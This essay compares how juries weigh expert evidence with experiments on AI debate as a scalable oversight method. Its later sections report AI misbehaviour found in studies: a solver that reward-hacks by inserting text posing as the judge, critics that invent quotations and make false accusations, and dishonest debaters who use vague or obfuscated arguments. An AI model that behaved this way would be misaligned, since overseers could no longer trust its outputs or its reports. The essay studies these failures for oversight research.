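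Cooper and colleagues tested what jurors do when they can't follow an expert. They showed 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, an hour-long video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company. The researchers varied only the biochemist's credentials and language. In some versions he had degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles, while in others he came from obscure colleges and had published much less. He gave his evidence either in plain words, such as "liver disease", or in jargon, such as "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the plain and technical versions equivalent in content.

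| Biochemist's testimony | Credentials | Jurors finding for the worker | Average estimated probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

When the testimony was hard to follow, jurors were more convinced by the expert with the better credentials. When it was plain, they were more convinced by the expert with weaker credentials, but the difference was not statistically significant. The jurors had paid attention, since they answered about seven in ten questions about the testimony correctly. They could remember what the experts said without being able to judge whether it was sound.

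The verdicts alone are weak evidence. Each group had only 12 to 16 people, so the gap between 91% and 64% amounts to about three jurors. Cooper and colleagues report it as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with groups that small. The probability estimates are stronger evidence. The video had no cross-examination and the jurors did not deliberate, so they lacked two of the main aids that courts provide.

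Jurors can also use an expert's pay as a shortcut. *The "Hired Gun" Effect* describes three experiments in which jurors neither liked nor believed experts who testified often for high fees, especially when the testimony was complex. The previous section reported that experts favour the side that hires them, so this suspicion may be sensible, but jurors can't tell from an expert's pay whether that expert is right.

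Two copies of the same AI model have the same credentials and the same fee, so a judge couldn't use either to choose between them. A judge who couldn't follow their arguments might rely on something else, such as which debater sounded more confident.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

A procedure can affect a lay judge's sensitivity, which means trusting good expert evidence more than bad, or their scepticism, which means trusting all expert evidence less. These effects are easy to confuse.

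Suppose jurors accept 70% of the sound studies they hear about and 60% of the flawed ones. After a lecture on the dangers of junk science, they accept 50% of the sound studies and 40% of the flawed ones. They reject more bad science than before, so the lecture might seem to have worked, but they are no better at telling the difference. A lesson that taught them to recognise flaws might instead lead them to accept 80% of the sound studies and 50% of the flawed ones. How often they judge a study correctly depends on how many of the studies are sound:

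| Share of studies that are sound | Before | More sceptical | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 51% | 77% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| 10% | 43% | 59% | 53% |

In this example, scepticism does harm when most of the evidence is good, makes no difference when half of it is good, and works better than the lesson when nearly all of it is bad. A regulator who knew that most safety claims were false could do quite well by distrusting all of them, but without that knowledge would need sensitivity.

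To measure sensitivity, an experiment must include both sound and flawed evidence. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reports one in which 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse case. The defence expert described his own study of witness memory, which was either sound or had one of three flaws. The same flaws could turn up in a study of the firm that welded the footbridge:

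- *A missing control group.* The researcher finds cracks in half of the firm's bridges, but never checks how often other firms' bridges crack.
- *A confound.* She does compare the firms, but this one builds mostly by the sea, where salt might cause the cracks.
- *Experimenter bias.* The inspector knows which firm built each bridge and expects this one's to be worse.

Jurors rated the sound study higher than the one with no control group, but they rated the other two flawed studies about as highly as the sound one. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez had reported the same pattern in 2009. Without help, then, jurors can detect some flaws in a study but miss others that could matter just as much.

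### When an opponent points out the flaw

In an adversarial trial, jurors may only have to recognise a flaw that the opposing side has pointed out.

The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested this in 2008, and the results were discouraging. Mock jurors read a transcript of a criminal trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read no reply. Others read testimony from a prosecution expert who either gave a standard rebuttal or addressed the methods of the defence expert's study.

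Jurors who read either reply from the opposing expert trusted all the expert testimony less and convicted more often. It made no difference whether the defence expert's research was good or bad, or whether the opposing expert discussed its methods. The replies made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling good research from bad. If overseers of AI react the same way, a critic could defeat a sound safety claim as easily as a false one just by objecting.

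Another mock trial had a more encouraging result. Its 155 jurors heard invalid testimony matching hairs in a sexual assault case, and they acquitted more often when a defence expert explained the testimony's limits. Instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts. But every juror heard invalid testimony, so the experiment can't show whether the defence expert would also have led them to reject valid testimony.

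Cross-examination did better in at least one case. Austin and Kovera's *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence* (2015) found, as its title indicates, that cross-examination can teach jurors about this flaw. Jurors also find this flaw the easiest to recognise on their own, so the result may not carry over to confounds or a biased inspector.

The difference between the two methods may come from who confirms the problem. When an opposing expert attacks a study, jurors hear two qualified people disagree and may decide that experts will say anything. If a lawyer instead asks "Did you check any bridges built by other firms?" and the expert answers "No", both sides have accepted the fact, and jurors only have to see why it matters. Such a concession would be just as useful in AI debate, because the judge would no longer have to decide which debater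 to believe on that point.

The lawyer still has to know what to ask. LSU Law Center raised this problem about cross-examination in general, and research on lawyers supports it. In *Making Science Clear in Court*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Kovera concludes that judges, lawyers and juries are all poor at evaluating expert evidence, and that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors only sometimes. Judges in the United States decide which expert testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear, but many lack the scientific training to do it well, so replacing jurors with professional judges would not remove the problem. Agreement between judges and juries is also less reassuring in technical cases, since neither may have understood the science.

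### When the witness was right

Cross-examination can make honest witnesses abandon correct answers. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne studied five- and six-year-olds who had visited a police station. When the researchers later questioned the children in the style of a cross-examining lawyer, they changed many of their earlier answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras found that cross-examination also made adult eyewitnesses less accurate.

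An honest AI debater with no text to quote might back down under pressure, as the children did. To the judge, it would then look as if good questions had exposed a lie.

The same questions can therefore produce a useful admission from an expert and a false one from an eyewitness. Admissions are more useful when someone can check them. Anyone can read a published study to see whether it had a control group, but no one can directly check a child's memory of a police station.

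### Changing the procedure

Courts have tried to help lay judges by changing how experts give evidence. The most direct way is to appoint their own expert, as the inquisitorial judge in the bridge case did. In the early 1990s the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, surveyed federal judges about appointing experts. Most had never done it. The judges who had done it said the outcome was nearly always consistent with the expert's advice.

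That result would be very encouraging if the appointed experts were right, but the survey couldn't check that, and the judge or jury may have done little more than adopt their opinion. The court also has to decide in advance whom to trust, and the same problem makes it hard to rely on a neutral AI investigator.

Australian courts did a lot to develop another remedy, concurrent evidence, also called "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet beforehand and write down where they agree and disagree. They then give evidence together, answering the judge's questions and often questioning each other. *The Effectiveness of Expert Evidence*, by the Australian barrister Livesey (2017), discusses experts' failings under headings such as "Nobody likes to disappoint a patron" and "The gravy train", and includes concurrent evidence among the solutions.

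The format addresses one weakness of ordinary cross-examination by having someone who understands the subject look for flaws. A metallurgist is more likely than a lawyer to notice that another metallurgist tested the wrong part of a weld. It is also the courtroom procedure that most resembles AI debate, because the experts answer each other directly. But support for it comes largely from judges and lawyers who have used it, and they rarely learn which expert was right. A quicker or more confident speaker could dominate the discussion just as easily as a more accurate one.

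During deliberation, jurors who have misunderstood something may hear it explained by someone who understood it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that talking might also make jurors realise they were relying on an expert's credentials. But they also suggest that jurors who had followed the testimony might fall back on credentials when others disagree with them. A juror who claims to know some chemistry could also end up leading the rest.

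Kalven and Zeisel found that the side with a majority on a jury's first vote won about nine times out of ten. Deliberation may therefore mostly confirm what jurors already think, whether most of them have understood the evidence or been misled by the same expert's impressive CV. In simulated child sexual abuse trials that tested ways of correcting jurors' misconceptions, acquittals rose unexpectedly after deliberation. The researchers took this as a sign that such experiments needed better control groups. The rise could mean that jurors had understood the evidence better, or only that discussion had made them more cautious.

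Other reforms aim to help jurors follow the evidence. Valerie Hans, who also worked on the 2005 replication, recommends letting jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the case during the trial, along with clearer presentation of scientific evidence and tutorials on it. Cooper's experiment gives some support to clearer presentation, since jurors stopped favouring the better-credentialed expert once he spoke plainly enough for them to follow. Tutorials might help jurors notice confounds and experimenter bias, which they miss on their own. Researchers would have to test the tutorials on sound studies as well as flawed ones, because a tutorial that only taught jurors to distrust scientists would also lead them to doubt the flawed studies.

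## How judges have fared in AI debate experiments

AI debate experiments can measure how often judges are right, but the results depend heavily on what researchers compare debate with and how they make the judge weaker than the debaters.

### Consultants and weakened judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which an expert argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, so accuracy above that shows some ability to tell honest consultants from dishonest ones. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a system learns to please someone who can't check its claims.

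Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline for debate because experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time. People don't normally tell an AI system to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, and a good system is wrong less than half the time. Some researchers therefore use "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it chose. Others record the judge's answer before she hears any arguments, since debate could beat consultancy and still leave her no more accurate than she was alone.

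Experimenters can make the judge weaker than the debaters by giving her less information or by choosing a judge with less expertise. Suppose the question is whether the welds on a footbridge were sound. In the first design, only the debaters have the inspection records, so a debater can win by quoting the right line. In the second, the judge has the records too but knows much less metallurgy than the debaters, so a debater has to get her to understand that line.

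Michael and colleagues used the first design. Their questions were about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters in length, which the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could quote from the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge had some verifiable evidence. Quotation limits meant a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

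The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. If *p* was her final probability for the right answer and *t* was the number of times she had asked for another round, her score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who put 70% on the right answer lost about 0.51 points, and one who put 95% on it lost only 0.07. But a judge who was 95% sure of the wrong answer lost 4.32. This scoring rule rewards judges for reporting their real confidence. It also makes another round worthwhile only if they expect to learn from it, so their choice is similar to the one overseers with limited time face.

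### The first experiments

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the two earliest studies, which tested human-written debates on hard reading-comprehension questions. One used a single turn per side and the other used two. Neither kind of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence. More skilful experts should miss important points less often and obscure the evidence more often, which is a good reason to expect debate's advantage to grow as AI systems improve.

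A third of the mistakes in debates came from judges who stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their minds. This gave the debaters no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. The 2018 proposal had warned against stopping as soon as the judge feels sure.

With GPT-4 as the debater, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suspected that the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the procedure to matter. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues, also using hidden texts, found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, both human and AI. Judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. Human judges were up to 88% accurate. The advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could read the text.

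In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges complete problems, including some in mathematics, coding and logic. Judges weren't consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

Much of the early success therefore came from debaters finding relevant passages and showing them to a judge who hadn't read the text. Lawyers do this too, and it is useful. But we can infer little from it about how well debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and can't follow it.

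### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinions about the stories, because they had never heard of them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. Mainstream beliefs didn't guarantee good answers. For example, someone who is sure that masks work may still misjudge a claim about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

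In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. The consultancies used the same format with a single GPT-4o. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
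| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise larger differences between the groups, but these come from comparing debate with consultancy at the end. Debate finished 15.2 points ahead among mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead among sceptical ones, and the second gap could be due to chance. The mainstream gap is larger because consultancy made those judges do so much worse.

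The harm came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Mainstream judges who had started out right kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time when they faced such a consultant. Adding an opponent gave some protection, with mainstream judges going from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. There was no clear evidence that debate was better than consultancy at correcting judges who had started out wrong, so its main benefit in this study was that fewer judges gave up a right answer.

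Some of the researchers who had tested whether AI debaters argue better for what they believe then ran a larger study of human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and had each judge a single session. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each development, the researchers wrote a true and a false general view, and ten pairs of specific statements that fitted them. For example, a person who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept a false statement about American policy on them in the 1970s. About half the participants started with the false general view.

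Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate. Judges in that group started below 50% accuracy, so ignoring the debate and guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Random guessing would not have given the consultancy group a similar gain. The two groups' final accuracies differed by about nine points, close to the ten-point gap in the COVID-19 study. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% was also far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues reported in an experiment where judges could rely on genuine quotations from a hidden text.

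Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helps judges answer related questions. A separate group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but the difference from chance was not significant (*p* = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests). The two debate groups had similar final scores, which the researchers took as a sign that the benefit transfers. This is very weak evidence, because the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

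Judges were more often right when they were more confident. Among people asked about a statement after judging debates on it, 61.3% of final answers were right. That rose to 74% for answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 added only one more percentage point and left 27.6% of the answers. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and send the others to be reviewed again. The stated numbers shouldn't be taken literally, though, because both Michael's judges and Rahman's were overconfident when they felt most certain.

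Judges also respond to factors unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that argumentative style alone moved verdicts by 8.6 points, though they had preselected the debates for their likely effect. Skilful persuasion is also no longer scarce. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion human debaters.

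### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that several judges might vote. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right just 35.2% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

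Carro and colleagues formed panels of human judges from verdicts that people had already given in other parts of the experiment, so the panels never met. They counted votes in two ways, by simple majority and by weighting each vote by the judge's confidence. With weighting, a judge who was 90% sure that the ground under the bridge had failed would outvote two who blamed the welds with confidence of 40% and 30%. Simple majorities were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. The accuracy of weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best final result for human judges in the study.

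Other participants met in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. They were 63% accurate after reading the debate and 62.2% accurate after up to ten minutes of discussion. Discussion with two AI models added about three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Real and mock juries talk until they agree, and Kalven and Zeisel found that the majority on the first vote usually got its way.

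Panels of AI judges also deferred to majorities, and more clearly. The researchers told each AI judge to adopt the true or the false general view, then built panels in which one view outnumbered the other by a single judge. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, a judge in the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Overall accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When the panels did not have to agree, a lone judge changed its answer more often if that answer was right than if it was wrong.

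Panels that mixed models from different developers did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell slightly. Carro and colleagues had also given the mixed judges different ages, backgrounds and other personal details, so they can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference. Still, the result is what one would expect from voting, since copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and a vote corrects fewer mistakes when the voters share them.

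### AI models as judges

AI judges would have to decide most of the debates used in training, but the evidence for them is more mixed than it is for human judges.

In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged debates with 69.8% accuracy, about the same as people. Its accuracy reached 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it the demographic details and beliefs of their human participants and told the debaters about them. In Carro and colleagues' study, many AI judges already knew the answers before the debate, probably from their training data, so debate could lead them to wrong ones. A weak judge that starts with the right answer may do better without a debate. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which was almost certainly not due to chance.

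Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how judges that benefit from debate differ from those that don't. A model called the proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. Neither had to defend a position it considered wrong. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

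The judge was measured by macro-F1 rather than accuracy, because accuracy can make a judge that approves everything look good. If 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong answers. This judge gets 82% on the first and zero on the second, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

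| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
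| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column shows how often correct verdicts came after the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the three successful pairings treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, while those in the other two tended to treat it as testimony and summarise it. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic knows better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says.

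The paper acknowledges that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models. The size of the gains also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, the gain on programming fell from 14 points to 7.3. But the proposed test is practical. Before relying on debate, a developer can measure whether its critic beats its judge and read some transcripts to see whether the judge does any checking.

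In the successful pairings, judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. These approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while rejections of correct solutions hardly changed. The judges had become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones as well as more sceptical, which the opposing experts in Levett and Kovera's mock trial had failed to achieve. On the programming problems, two proposers arguing independently didn't help the judge as much as a critic did, so the gain didn't come merely from giving the judge more to read. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit, and further argument almost never changed the verdict once the judge had seen the critic's opening statement.

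### Asking the experts to settle it themselves

If a weak judge struggles to referee an argument, the experts could try to resolve it before the judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, taken from human mediation, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gathered 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. In the debate version, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the premise or step they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer.

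The weak judges averaged 19.6% accuracy without help. Debate raised this to 49.2%, about what they would have scored by picking one of the two experts at random. When the experts made their arguments without interacting, accuracy was 57.0%. The cooperative version gave 62.1% and beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set.

With one of the two pairs of experts, Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strengths. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. This fits Irving and Askell's intuition that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. It also raises a concern about using debate for oversight, because the gap in ability between judge and debaters should widen as AI improves.

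Cooperation also has a serious weakness. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer, so the procedure's accuracy mostly reflected the experts' own accuracy. On average, the better expert in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time before any discussion. An overseer who knew which expert to trust could therefore have done slightly better by skipping the discussion and using that expert's initial answer.

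Jiang and colleagues assume that experts generally follow instructions and reason honestly. They say that a fundamentally dishonest model would undermine both cooperation and debate, but it seems unlikely to harm both equally. If only one expert is honest, the judge in a debate can at least see their disagreement, whereas two cooperating experts might agree on the dishonest one's answer. Concurrent evidence in court avoids part of this problem because the experts also record what they still disagree about.

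### Training systems through debate

The experiments described so far used debaters as their developers had released them, or at most selected the debaters' more persuasive arguments. The 2018 proposal, however, was to train systems by debate, which is a much harder test because training can teach debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters through self-play on questions about hidden stories and found that judges became more accurate. Two studies from 2026 trained models to solve mathematical problems instead.

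The larger models were in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge takes the place of human raters. The researchers compared three ways of training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class:

- *Single player.* A solver writes a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour.
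- *Debate.* The same model also plays a critic, which attacks the solution before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
- *Known answers.* The solver earns a reward whenever its final answer matches the correct one. This gives a rough ceiling for the other two.

The first two methods used the correct answers only for measurement, not for training. The judge, which stayed the same throughout, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook it.

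Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall, which is reward hacking. It had learned to add remarks written as if by the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the single player and 77.3% for training on known answers. Debate closed 2.1 points of that 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. The gain is modest, and debate took longer to reach its peak. But accuracy then stayed near the peak, which is more valuable because developers who can't check the answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to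 stop training.

The improvement depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs with no limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words largely solved this, though the critic still sometimes dominated at 150 words. The limits also left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that current models trained by debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

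Even with the limit, the critic did not learn to review honestly. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. In some runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but this did not change what it learned, because it earned rewards only by winning votes against the solver. Some of its objections exposed real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about wording, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

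The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic behaved worse, making up quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add nothing, but their critics had not been through training that rewarded bluffing, and a right of reply probably matters more when the opponent has learned to abuse the last word.

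In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well, but it learned only slowly to persuade the judge of the truth. An honest debater may know that its opponent is wrong and still lose because the judge is stubborn or inconsistent, a limit that the 2018 theory leaves out.

Wells and colleagues reported a less favourable result the same year, using a similar set-up and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting the length of its reasoning. That might explain the difference,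 but nobody has tested it by changing one feature of the set-up at a time.

The two studies agree on more than their headline results suggest. In both, training by debate improved the solver's answers, but critics learned to raise false objections, which can persuade the judge. In mathematics, the judge also has something definite to check. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in subjects without clear answers, where developers most need a method like debate.

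### Which of these judges resemble jurors

Debate has done best in the hidden-story experiments, where judges were in nearly the same position as jurors. A juror didn't witness the events in dispute and has to rely on people who know more about them, but can usually trust that the exhibits are real. However, Michael and colleagues showed their judges the right answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes, which no court can do for jurors.

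Like jurors, the people who judged COVID-19 claims and the participants in Carro and colleagues' study also arrived with opinions. The latter each judged just one dispute, as most jurors do. The gains in these two studies are probably a better guide to what an ordinary person gets from hearing both sides of an unfamiliar argument.

Mock jurors who can't follow a biochemist's testimony are closer to Elasky and colleagues' AI judges, which had all the evidence but had to work out what it meant. Debate helped some of these judges a lot and others not at all. The judges that summarised a critic's objection without checking it behaved rather like jurors who hear two experts disagree and never find out which one is right. But an AI judge can rerun a calculation or rework a puzzle in seconds, which a juror can't do in the jury box, so the successful pairings may be weak evidence about juries.

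Training by debate has no real counterpart in court. Kenton and colleagues kept the same judge throughout, and each verdict changed how the solver and the critic argued the next time, so the debaters had plenty of time to learn which bad arguments the judge would accept. Courts dismiss jurors after the verdict and summon different people for the next trial, which gives lawyers little chance to learn any one jury's weaknesses.

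## Rules of evidence, burdens of proof and arguments too long to check

Each jury sits only once, but lawyers have had centuries to learn what sways juries. Courts respond partly by keeping some evidence from jurors. AI debate also depends on rules, such as the word limits that Kenton and colleagues set for the critics in their experiments. A rule helps a lay judge if it stops arguments that would mislead her, but misleading arguments that are too long to check have proved very hard to stop.

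### What jurors don't get to hear

American federal courts start from a generous principle. Evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and a court admits relevant evidence unless some other rule keeps it out. Most of evidence law consists of those other rules, and many of them exist because lawmakers expect jurors to misuse what they hear. In the trial over the collapsed footbridge, the judge might exclude:

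- *Unfairly prejudicial evidence.* Photographs of the injured don't help to show whether the welds or the supports failed, but they could make jurors want somebody to pay.
- *Character evidence.* The town can't argue that the foreman is a careless man, so he was probably careless with this bridge.
- *Hearsay.* A woman offers to testify that her sister saw the welders working in heavy rain. The sister isn't in court, so the firm's lawyer can't cross-examine her about what she saw. This rule has a long list of exceptions.
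- *Unreliable expert methods.* An expert claims that he can find bad welds by tapping them and listening.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to examine an expert's method before the jury hears the result. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence* lists three things the party offering the expert must show the judge: sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the case.

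The committee that drafts these rules has tried to extend the test to machines. Its proposed Rule 707, quoted by the legal blogger Bexis (2025), would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the same standard as an expert's testimony. The proposal drew two hearings and more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered such evidence (Williams, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). In June 2026 a more senior committee sent the proposal back for revision and further study (timeline from the law firm Proskauer), so American courts still have no special rule for an AI system's unsupported claims.

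### Borrowing the rules for AI debate

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has suggested that designers of AI debate learn from evidence law. Courts are among the few places where people with a great deal at stake argue in front of a human judge, under detailed rules, with truth as a stated aim. Debates in parliaments and election campaigns have high stakes too, but they are more theatrical and put fewer limits on speakers. Designers could treat the rules of evidence as a list of arguments that tend to mislead, then train debaters not to use those arguments or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

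Training debaters to follow a rule and having a mediator screen their arguments would probably fail in different ways. A debater that loses points for attacking its opponent's character will learn to avoid the attacks that the scoring detects, and it may find subtler ones. A mediator doesn't change the debater's habits, so it has to catch every attempt. In both cases, somebody has to be able to apply the rule without knowing the answer to the question being debated. A trial judge, for example, can recognise hearsay without knowing whether it is true. A mediator that could recognise every misleading argument could settle the question itself, which would make the debate unnecessary.

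A serious objection to borrowing from evidence law is that it has purposes besides finding the truth, so it excludes information that an AI overseer would want. Suppose the firm strengthens the welds on its other bridges after the collapse. The town generally can't use this to prove that the firm was at fault, because lawmakers don't want to discourage repairs. The town also can't find out what the firm told its own lawyer, though that might be the most informative evidence in the case.

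A designer would therefore have to check each rule and keep those that still make sense when accuracy is the main aim. Even those rules reflect what lawmakers believe about jurors, and an AI judge may have different weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues set their word limits by watching one particular judge, and could then count how often it was right. That seems a better way to find rules for debate than copying them from a statute, although statutes may be a source of rules to test.

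### Rules made for debate

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes rules developed in much this way. People debated physics problems in front of lay judges. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning, but each had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the problems were hard for them. When a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, the researchers changed the rules.

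Some dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the conversation away from their weak points. The new rules required both sides to state explicit claims, and the next round addressed one disputed claim. Other dishonest debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. For AI systems, Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement and letting the opponent question that copy later, which they call cross-examination. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't tailor its explanation to what happened afterwards. This is stricter than courtroom cross-examination, because a human witness can usually guess what the lawyer is trying to establish. People can't be copied, so in the human version a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions.

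These rules dealt with evasion and vagueness, but debaters could still win with a long false argument when their opponent knew it was wrong and could not find the faulty step. This reference calls such an argument an obfuscated argument.

### A fault that nobody can find

Alice is defending the false claim that bad welds brought down the bridge. Someone has tossed a coin and sealed it in a box. Alice argues that the coin landed heads, and that if it landed heads, bad welds brought down the bridge. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of Alice's steps is false, the first if the coin landed tails and the second if it landed heads. Her opponent, Bob, knows that her conclusion is wrong, but he can't tell which step to attack without opening the box.

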